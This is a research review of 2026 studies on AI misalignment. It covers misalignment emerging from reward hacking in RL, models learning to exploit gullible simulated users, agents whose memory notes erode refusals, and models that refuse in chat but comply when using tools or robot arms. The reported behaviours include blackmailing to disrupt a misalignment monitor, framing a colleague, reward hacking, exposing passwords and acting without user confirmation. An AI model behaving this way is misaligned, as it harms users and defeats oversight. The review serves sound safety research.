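The experiment with Kimi and GPT-OSS found almost no misalignment. Both trained models scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test that it had also failed before training. The researchers also tried to cause misalignment by adding a warning to the training prompt that reward hacking was evil, so that a model could cheat only by defying its instructions. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, but the misalignment scores barely changed.

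A reproduction of Anthropic's study by the UK government's AI Security Institute had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained models from two open families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. In some runs, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In others, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, and the prompt did not mention the exploits. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses from models that had learned to cheat. The runs shown in which the prompt described the exploits are among the most misaligned of that type.

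| Model | Source of knowledge about exploits | Betley's questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
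| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

Most of the misalignment appeared in two tests. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In the other, it works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague so that the firm expands its AI program. The averages imply that the two tests missing from the table found no misalignment.

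The results also varied between runs and models. Two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. After training on the documents, Olmo 32B became clearly more misaligned than a copy that could not cheat. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker, because its non-cheating copy also became more misaligned. GPT-OSS 120b hardly changed when it learned of the exploits from the prompt, and neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents alone.

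Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on coding problems with faulty tests, using prompts that hinted at possible exploits. Their misalignment score, from 0 to 1, averages eight ratings from an automated audit with the rates of monitor disruption and framing. Five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than the scores of runs in a repaired version of the environment. This is evidence that experience with flawed coding tasks made the model less safe in unrelated situations, not just that safe behavior failed to carry over.

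Beigi and colleagues saw misalignment rise without giving their model hints or planting documents. As the model got better at recognizing exploits, it gave more misaligned answers to Betley's questions. Exploit recognition accounted for 77% of the variation in misalignment between versions saved during training. But both increased during training, so this correlation does not show that one caused the other.

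### Why the results differ

No experiment has varied all the likely causes one at a time. The table compares the main differences.

| Experiment | Models | How the models learned of the exploits | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini family | During training | None on the main test, but more deception |
| Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | During training | Almost none |
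| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | During training | Rose with exploit recognition |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompt or documents | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | Clear increase |

#### Planted documents

Synthetic documents about reward hacking might teach a model to treat cheating as part of a bad character. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b more misaligned, though not the two smaller models. *The Missing Half* (2026) also reports that knowledge planted in pretraining can lead to harmful behavior during later reinforcement learning. But such documents are not necessary for misalignment, since Jose and Stastny found it without them.

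Jose and Stastny also tried to protect Llama against misalignment by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. The model's stated attitude to cheating therefore poorly predicted how learning to cheat would affect it.

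A simpler method, called *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. This kept misalignment close to the level in models that had never learned to cheat, but Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from such prompts.

#### Choice of model

Some models may be less prone to this kind of spread. GPT-OSS 120b showed little misalignment in two experiments, while Llama showed a good deal. Supervised training on bad examples made both GPT-OSS and Kimi broadly misaligned, but they could still respond differently to reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that o3-mini became more misaligned under reinforcement learning if it had not had safety training, whereas earlier safety training made little difference in supervised training of GPT-4o.

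#### Variety of exploits

A model that uses the same few exploits on every problem might come to behave like a cheater in general, while one that needs many different exploits might learn them as separate techniques. This would fit the low misalignment of Kimi and GPT-OSS, which trained with a wide range of exploits, and the higher misalignment scores in experiments with only a few. But those experiments also differed in their models and prompts. To test the idea, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one with few exploits and the other with many.

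#### Weak training

More training might have produced more misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that in supervised fine-tuning, emergent misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly finished learning its task. Stopping early removed the misalignment and kept 93% of task performance on average. Kimi was hard to train, so weak training may explain its results. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-OSS, which cheated reliably.

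Longer training does not always increase misalignment. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, misalignment stopped rising once the model cheated nearly every time. They used GRPO, so when every answer in a group earned the same reward by cheating, the advantages were zero and the group no longer changed the weights.

#### Differences in measurement

Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies graded answers. Golechha and colleagues replaced the original graders because those graders had counted confused or nonsensical answers as misaligned. The strict replacement flagged only clear evil intent, deliberate harm and similar misconduct. Jose and Stastny's score includes milder ratings, such as whether the model did something "disappointing". A score of 0.30 in one study therefore can't be compared directly with a rate of 10% in the other, although each study's comparison with its own control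 is still valid.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that behave well in ordinary tests but badly when the prompt resembles their training prompt. A misalignment score near zero on standard tests therefore does not rule out misalignment on prompts like those used in training.

### Larger models can be safer in one environment and worse in another

Comparing more models in the same environments makes it easier to separate the model's effect from the environment's. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated environments. They tested each model in the environment where it had trained, so the study measures whether safe behavior learned earlier survives when an exploit is rewarded, not whether cheating spreads to other environments.

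The reward was another model's estimate of how satisfied the user would be. Half the users were "gameable", meaning that they preferred short-sighted advice that could harm them. The rest preferred sound advice. To measure selective harm, the researchers calculated

harm gap = average harm score with gameable users − average harm score with other users

A separate model scored each response from 1 to 10 for harmful exploitation, and the researchers used the largest gap that appeared during training.

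In Therapy Talk, the model acted as a therapist or life coach for people with ongoing problems such as substance abuse. Its prompt described gameable users as insecure and easy to persuade. In Action Advice, a general chatbot advised people who were considering something harmful for the first time, such as smoking to stay thin. The model could recognize gameable users only by their approval-seeking tone. In the third environment, the exploit was to echo a user's political views instead of giving a balanced answer.

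Larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk but did more harm in Action Advice and the political environment. The rank correlation, which compares the models' order by size with their order by harm, was −0.84 in Therapy Talk, +0.81 in Action Advice and +0.72 in the political environment. People ask for personal advice in both Therapy Talk and Action Advice, yet the same 11 models ranked in nearly opposite orders of risk in the two.

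#### What reversed the effect

To find the cause, the researchers changed Action Advice step by step to resemble Therapy Talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist alone removed the positive correlation between size and harm. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users made little reliable difference. When they also gave both groups of users messages in the same style, the correlation came close to the strongly negative one in Therapy Talk.

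Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs of what a user wants to hear. Because each change built on the last, the experiment does not show the effect of each one alone.

The models did not have to do harm to earn high rewards. In Therapy Talk, some responses to gameable users earned high rewards with little harm, and larger models tended to find these responses. For example, asking the user a question raised the reward in both advice environments.

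### The safety buffer

Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the resistance of larger models in Therapy Talk to on-policy training, which uses only the model's own answers. A model cannot learn from a harmful answer that it never gives, and earlier safety training can make such answers rare. The researchers call this protection a *safety buffer*.

A calculation shows how much rarity could matter. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p. The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt, so the chance that at least one was harmful is

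1 − (1 − p)⁵

The chance is about 41% if p is 10% and about 0.5% if p is 0.1%. Each model saw about 300 prompts from gameable users, so a model with the higher p would generate a harmful answer for about 123 of them, and a model with the lower p for only one or two. Training reinforces a harmful answer only if its reward is above the average for its group.

The researchers tested the explanation by training two 7-billion-parameter models that had not been turned into chat models. In Therapy Talk, both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of their own size did so little or not at all. Size alone therefore does not explain why the larger chat models exploited users less. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, but chat models have also learned to follow instructions, which could help them respond to the therapist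 role.

The o3-mini results support their view more directly, because Wang and colleagues compared models with and without safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data supply the bad answers, so a model isn't protected by being unlikely to generate them itself.

The buffer can fail, however. In Therapy Talk, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no increase in harm during the first half of training, but then its harm rose sharply and passed that of two smaller Qwen models. This may be because a rare harmful answer that earns a high reward becomes more likely, so training has more chances to reinforce it.

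On-policy training protects some models better than others. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4.1 with the exact inoculation prompt used in training. The model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after more on-policy training and 21.6% after training on another model's answers. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but did not help Qwen3-32B.

### Why most safety benchmarks failed to predict the outcome

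Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether seven existing safety benchmarks could predict which models would do harm after training. The table shows rank correlations with the harm gap. A higher score on the safety benchmarks means a safer model, so a benchmark that predicts harm well should have a strongly negative correlation. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Property before training | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political questions |
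|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84* | +0.81* | +0.72* |
| General capability | −0.63* | +0.90* | +0.76* |
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87* | −0.57 |
| DiscrimEval | −0.64* | +0.57 | +0.65* |
| Machiavelli | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

The main exception was the sycophancy benchmark, which measures the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. It predicted harm well in Action Advice, where the exploit was to tell users what they wanted to hear. It predicted harm less well in the political environment and did not predict it in Therapy Talk. Even in Action Advice, general capability was a slightly better predictor, so the sycophancy score may have added little.

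DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination, had significant correlations in two environments, but one was positive and the other negative. With seven benchmarks, three environments and only 11 models, one or two significant results could also occur by chance.

The reversal between environments explains much of the failure. A benchmark gives each model one score, so it produces only one ranking. That ranking cannot predict risk in both Therapy Talk and Action Advice if the models' order of risk nearly reverses between them. Predicting risk would require knowing which exploit each environment rewards and which cues it gives the model.

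The models' behavior before training did not show how they would behave afterward. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models all started Therapy Talk with a harm gap of zero but later diverged. Across all 11 models, the starting gap had no significant correlation with size, capability or sycophancy, even though some of these strongly predicted the gap after training. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that ordinary samples do not reveal how robust a model's safety training is.

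The study is limited because its users were simulated, its largest model had 14 billion parameters, and a second language model often disagreed with the one that supplied the rewards. The harm scores are more reliable, since they matched human ratings about as well as the human raters matched one another. Still, two environments with different risk rankings are enough to show that a single safety score can mislead.

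Predictions based on the training environment have done better. *SimHack* (2026) simulates how reward hacking will develop and estimates when it will begin. Its forecasts captured the effects of model size, learning rate and the order of prompts. Beigi and colleagues instead asked a model during training whether particular solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them and how they exploited a flaw. Versions of the model that answered well but cheated less than 5% of the time were cheating 37% of the time twenty training steps later. Versions that answered poorly but already cheated 15–30% of the time reached only 25%.

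## Experiments with agents that keep a memory of past tasks

A memory of past tasks can change an agent's behavior without any training, because the stored notes become part of its prompt. Several teams have found that notes from harmless tasks can make an agent more likely to carry out harmful tasks.

### How an experience memory works

Designs differ, but a typical experience memory works in five steps:

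1. The agent finishes a task, leaving a record of its actions and their results.
2. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded and distills the record into a short note, such as advice to find an object before trying to use it.
3. The system stores the note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. When a new task arrives, the system compares the task's embedding with those of the stored notes and retrieves the closest ones, often three.
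5. The system adds these notes to the prompt, and the agent starts work.

If x is the new task and M(x) the notes retrieved for it, the agent's output is

y = π([x; M(x)])

where π is the same policy as before. In an offline system, the notes come from a fixed set of earlier tasks. An online system keeps adding notes as the agent works.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories built only from harmless tasks. Web agents learned from 812 tasks on working copies of shops, forums and other sites, then were tested on 100 harmful browser tasks from BrowserART and 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. Household agents in a simulator learned from 269 ordinary chores and were tested on 269 hazardous ones from SafeAgentBench. The table shows attack success rates in percent,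 without and with an offline memory.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
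| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons. Some increases, such as Claude's six extra tasks on BrowserART, are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in every comparison.

With an online memory, attack success rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose only from about 52% to just over 55%.

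### Ruling out the length of the prompt

Notes make the prompt longer, and long prompts can affect a model's behavior whatever they contain. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra wording in the system instructions that matched the notes' average length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% without notes, 51% with notes from an online memory and 38% with the extra wording. Across the five models in this test, the notes raised the rate by 5 to 16 percentage points and the extra wording by 0 to 3. In the household tests, the extra wording also barely changed the rates.

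This rules out length as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the notes had to be relevant. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested relevance in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* using "skills", reusable written procedures for a kind of task. They measured the unsafe action rate, the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one action that broke the safety rules, even if it didn't finish the task. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, the rate was 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 53.4% with skills that matched the request.

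Zhao and colleagues found that household agents that retrieved seven or nine notes at a time were consistently less safe than those that retrieved one or three, although each note was harmless on its own. More notes also made GPT-4o less safe on the web.

### Why notes on finishing tasks encourage action

To find out what the notes were doing, three annotators examined cases in which adding them had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They gave each case one main cause:

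- *Sensitive execution*: the notes encouraged an action that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in this one. An agent asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet followed a note about activating key components first.
- *Standard execution*: the notes supplied a general routine. An agent asked to open a cabinet and break a window used advice about carrying out steps in sequence.
- *Format recovery*: the notes helped the agent produce a usable plan where its earlier output had been too badly structured to work.

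The first two causes together accounted for 83–100% of cases on BrowserART and 61–82% on SafeAgentBench, depending on the model. Format recovery is a gain in competence, so up to 39% of the SafeAgentBench cases don't show that the agent became more willing to do harm. The samples also seem small. Claude's percentages on BrowserART fit a total of 11 cases, while its attack success rate rose by the equivalent of only five tasks. If the annotators saw every case, about six other tasks must have changed from unsafe to safe.

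Zhao and colleagues call the underlying problem an execution bias. Notes from harmless tasks describe how to complete them, because none of those tasks required the system to stop. When a harmful request resembles an earlier task, the system retrieves a method for carrying it out but no reason to refuse. Hahm and colleagues' training records also lacked reasons to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the skills they gave Qwen3-30B. The table shows the model's unsafe action rate in percent. LPS-Bench is a benchmark of long computer tasks.

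| Added to the prompt | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3 | 22.8 | 53.8 |
| Full skills | 86.7 | 30.7 | 66.2 |
| Skills without the procedures | 67.3 | 16.8 | 58.5 |
| Skills without the descriptions | 78.7 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Original records of the same tasks | 70.7 | 24.8 | 60.0 |

Without the step-by-step procedures, the skills did little or no harm on two of the three benchmarks. The original records were also less harmful than the skills distilled from them. Rewriting a record as a skill changes its length, wording and structure at once, so it is unclear which change makes the skill more harmful.

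Even procedures written by experts raised the unsafe action rate, by 12.7 points on average, so careless note-taking does not explain the problem. When the researchers refined the skills over 100 steps using feedback from harmless tasks, success on harmless tasks rose by another 9.6 points and the unsafe action rate rose by another 4.9 points.

The results for individual requests help separate the agent's willingness to do harm from its competence. Of 151 harmful requests that Qwen3-30B had handled safely without skills, 50 led to an unsafe action when it had them. Only 11 of the 165 requests it had handled unsafely became safe. In 24 of the 50 cases, the agent still failed to complete the harmful task, so being better at finishing tasks can't explain them. Some may still reflect greater competence, if the agent had previously got stuck before it could do harm.

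### Refusal notes

A deployed agent will meet some harmful requests, and its memory will record how it dealt with them. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by mixing 50 harmful tasks with the harmless ones and controlling which notes the agent kept. When it kept only notes on harmful tasks it had completed, the attack success rate kept rising. When it kept notes on refusals, alone or alongside notes on completed harmful tasks, most of the rise disappeared.

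The refusal notes also lowered success on harmless tasks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. They report task success but not refusals, so part of the drop could have another cause. For example, the agent retrieved only three notes at a time, so a refusal note may have replaced a useful one.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measured over-refusal by placing examples of refusals in the prompt before ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of these tasks without the examples, 9.2% with five and 14.8% with twenty. Qwen3-30B never refused more than 1%, so the side effects of refusal notes probably depend heavily on the model.

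Safety notes can also generalize across kinds of attack. *Membrane* (2026) organizes its notes by an attack's strategy instead of the attack's topic. In agent tests, a memory built from one kind of jailbreak and then frozen kept 88% of its detection score against another kind.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) found that replacing the malicious tasks in an agent's history with harmless ones reduced harm in a later session from 13.1% to 1.5%. That session contained only harmless tasks, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested harmful requests when they found that harmless experience is risky. Both results can be true, because harmless experience may make an agent more compliant with people who want to do harm without making it cause much harm during ordinary work.

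### Gradual and sudden changes

The earlier paper *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger loss of refusals in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of software repair tasks three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. With these strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases it neither refused nor succeeded, so the attack success rate understates the change in its willingness.

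Shao and colleagues also studied agents that learn the wrong lesson from good ratings. They wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each followed by a new request. In one, a medical agent with a history of successfully calming patients told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the memory. The results show that a memory can mislead strong models, but they don't show how often real memories do, because the researchers wrote the histories themselves.

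In another test, a customer service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B collected its own experience over 100 simulated conversations. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. When Shao and colleagues instead let models train their own weights on self-generated tasks, safety declined gradually.

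An agent with a memory could plausibly change suddenly, since one new note can appear in many later prompts. But this experiment covered a single scenario, with ten test requests at each checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe early on and then leveled off, so memories do not always cause an abrupt collapse in safety.

### Carrying notes from one domain to another

Most of these experiments stay within one broad domain. Agents with notes from web tasks are tested on harmful web tasks, those with memories of chores on hazardous chores, and those with memories of software repairs on requests for harmful code.

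*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest cross-domain test. Agents carried out 20 kinds of minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user said it didn't need to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session, it faced a simulated high-stakes task in which inspecting the environment would reveal a reason to check with the user before acting.

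Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each acted without checking less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 81% of coding tasks and 79% of everyday tasks, and Opus in 49% and 58%. This is damage in the strict sense, because the same models behaved safely without the notes. The damage was about as great outside coding as within it, with the rates for the two domains differing by at most 9 points in all five models compared.

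However, these notes record a user's permission, whereas the ones Zhao and colleagues studied record a way of doing a task. Of 599 notes, 93% recorded broader permission than the user had given. Overbroad notes are only part of the problem, since full transcripts of the same chores still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%. The system also loaded the notes automatically. A memory that retrieves only the notes most similar to the current task might never bring up a coding note during a household payment, for example.

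The same study found that personal conversations can affect technical judgments. Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect math solutions when it had notes from conversations in which users described a painful event and asked for kindness, compared with 22% without notes.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether unrelated experience makes an existing risk worse. Their agents had written themselves workflow notes that would expose passwords if followed uncritically. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated developer work to the memory. In all seven combinations of model and software platform, exposure became more frequent as the memory grew. With GPT-5.4, it reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other. The added text often mentioned configurations and services, which may have made access to passwords seem routine. The researchers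 didn't test neutral text of the same length, so length could be part of the cause. Zhao and colleagues' control doesn't settle this, because it matched the length of only a few notes.

#### How skills carry over

Skills can also transfer between domains through notes, usually with smaller effects. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on six benchmarks, using only notes from other benchmarks. General lessons, such as writing a quick test to check a fix, raised GPT-5 mini's average score from 52.3% to 56.0%. Raw records raised the average only to 53.4% and lowered scores on two benchmarks. In one case, the agent copied a command from a record and caused an error because the new environment was different. In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), starting with experience from another domain helped in all six domain pairs tested, by 2.6 to 5.1 points.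 But in *REINS* (2026), a driving system that started with a memory from a different driving domain did worse at first, and recovered only if it could add new rules.

Distilled notes thus transferred skills further than raw records did, and they also harmed safety more in most of the comparisons by Liang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. A plausible reason is that distilling a record into a note removes details of the original situation. This makes the note useful in more situations, but it can also remove the conditions under which the advice was safe. None of these experiments measured both skill and safety with the same notes in a distant domain, so they don't show whether the effect on skill or the effect on safety carries over more strongly.

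### Inspecting, filtering and deleting notes

An agent's memory is much easier to undo than a change to its weights. People can erase the whole memory. They can also read the notes and delete a single one, which has no simple equivalent in a trained network.

Reading the notes is not a reliable safeguard, though. Liang and colleagues found that ratings of how broad a note was did not consistently predict unsafe actions. Zhao and colleagues' notes contain no harmful content, so an ordinary filter for such content would not catch them.

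Another option is to change how the agent uses its notes. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and make its own decision. This raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks retrieved notes before the agent answers. In two simulated offices, it caught 97% and 98% of the cases in which memory would have led to a violation. However, its overall scores suggest that about half of its warnings were false alarms.

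Zhang and colleagues left the skills in place and had a separate checker review each action before it took effect. On LPS-Bench, this cut Qwen3-30B's unsafe action rate from 66.2% to 20.0%. Success on harmless tasks fell from 60.0% to 52.3%, still slightly above the 50.8% the agent achieved without skills.

Deleting a bad note may also come too late, because the agent may already have used it to write other notes, build a tool or advise another agent, and the lesson would remain there. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair what an agent has derived from a bad note, or on whether the unsafe behavior returns once the agent starts learning again.

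## Comparisons of released models across chat, tools and robots

The experiments described so far changed what an agent had learned. Other studies give a released model the same harmful request in different settings and compare how often it refuses. These studies require no training, so outside researchers can run them even on commercial models.

### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law for *Behavior Beyond Text*. Each request came in three versions: a plain chat prompt, a prompt for a model with five tools, and a more pressing prompt for the same model and tools. The harmful prompts formed 384 matched sets. Twenty fixed rules, one for each tool, flagged unsafe calls, such as those that asked for protected health data or left out a required approval. On harmless requests, the rules flagged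 only 1.4–3.4% of runs, depending on the model.

The main measure is

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / all requests refused in chat

The measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model can't score badly just because it rarely refuses. The table gives percentages for the ordinary tool prompts, and the last column can be calculated from the other three.

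| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 54 | 52 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 35 | 29 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 17 | 13 | 24 |

Refusals in chat poorly predicted behavior with tools. Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen made almost twice as many unsafe tool calls. Still, all five models made fewer unsafe calls on requests they had refused in chat than on the others.

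Command R looks safest mainly because it rarely used its tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. More pressing prompts raised divergence to 66% in Qwen and 35% in Mistral, but not in the other three models. A safety reminder in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) lowered divergence in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

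### What the internal refusal signal explains

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the gap in the models' internal activations. For each model, they took the average activations over harmful chat prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a direction, and the refusal signal is how far a prompt's activations lie along it.

The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. A randomly chosen run with an unsafe call had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one 76–86% of the time.

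To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its value in the matching chat prompt. This prevented 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made few. In most of these cases the model stopped calling tools instead of making a safer call. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. The signal therefore affects whether a model calls tools more than how safely it uses them, and it explains only part of the gap.

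The signal is also an imperfect measure of refusal, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more in chat. Llama's results are less certain than the others because its rate of unsafe calls was 29% in the main experiment but 61% in this one.

### Wording, tools and the format of their descriptions

The prompts with tools also named specific tools, which the chat prompts did not. The gap could therefore come from the wording as well as from the tools, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* provides a cleaner test by keeping each *AgentHarm* request the same and changing the instructions around it. The table shows refusal rates averaged over the eight open models in that study.

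| Setting | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat | 92 |
| Instructions for an agent, but no tools | 94 |
| Tools visible, model told to answer in words | 77 |
| The same, with agent instructions that also ask for tool calls | 69 |
| Tools visible, model told to act | 53 |

Telling the models that they were agents had little effect on refusals. Showing them the tools made all eight refuse less often, even when the instructions asked for an answer in words. The models still represented the harm internally, but with tools, that representation had to be stronger before they refused.

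Part of the effect may come from how the tools are described. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but 3% of the same requests as an agent. They then measured how well the model's internal refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding tool descriptions in the usual machine-readable format weakened this separation much more than adding harmless text of similar length. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text restored most of the lost separation, but keeping the format and replacing the words with nonsense did not.

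The format also affected how often models refused. Pan and colleagues had four models judge in a separate step whether a request was unsafe before acting on it. The average refusal rate on *AgentHarm* rose from 24% to 45% when this step used the structured descriptions, and to 71% when it used plain text. A model may therefore fail to refuse in a setting where it could still recognize the harm.

### From text to robot arms

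*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five tasks for a two-armed robot. One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll. The other four were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver in a toaster, put a lithium power bank in water, and pour ammonia and bleach into one cup.

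The researchers ran the full comparison in simulation. For each model and task, they took ten samples in text and five for each way of controlling the robot. They then tested six of the models on a physical robot.

| Setting | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Text: user asks for instructions | 73 |
| Text: model told it controls a robot and asked for a plan | 84 |
| Simulation: model writes control code, without images | 25 |
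| Simulation: model sees images and moves the grippers | 19 |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18 |
| Simulation: model sees images and sets joint angles | 19 |
| Physical robot: grippers, six models, 612 trials | 18 |
| Physical robot: joint angles, three models, 252 trials | 41 |

The three models that set joint angles on the physical robot had refused 31% of the time in simulation, so the higher rate in the last row comes partly from the choice of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the most extreme case. It refused every request in text and none on the physical robot.

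The text requests named the dangerous objects, while the robot instructions used vaguer words such as "the can". The list of objects controlled for this difference. When given the same list and asked for a plan in text, models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples, the toaster task in 53 and the power bank task in 68. Models moving the grippers never refused any of the three, so missing information about the objects doesn't explain the gap.

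Models went along with the burner task in 174 physical-robot runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models cited such hazards in text. Their compliance therefore does not mean they knowingly accepted the danger. They seem to have failed to apply what they knew, which is a failure of skill as much as of disposition. In other runs, models misidentified an object, as when GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll as a doll.

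GPT-5.6 Sol shows the clearest failure of disposition. In text, it always refused to stab the doll. Given the same list of objects and control of the simulated grippers, it identified the doll and tried to stab it in every trial, though stabbing a doll injures nobody.

The doll task also shows that models can be more cautious when controlling a robot than when answering in text. Anthropic's two models complied with every text request for instructions. On the physical robot, the four models not named Sol, including Anthropic's two, refused 70 of 78 gripper trials with the doll, so Anthropic's models must have refused most of theirs. About half of all doll refusals made before the robot moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant, a doubt that cannot arise when the text says "doll".

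Each task had only one wording, and a language model labeled the simulated trials. With five tasks, the overall rates depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. The large drop on the same tasks and objects is better evidence than any single percentage.

### Whether refusal is the right measure

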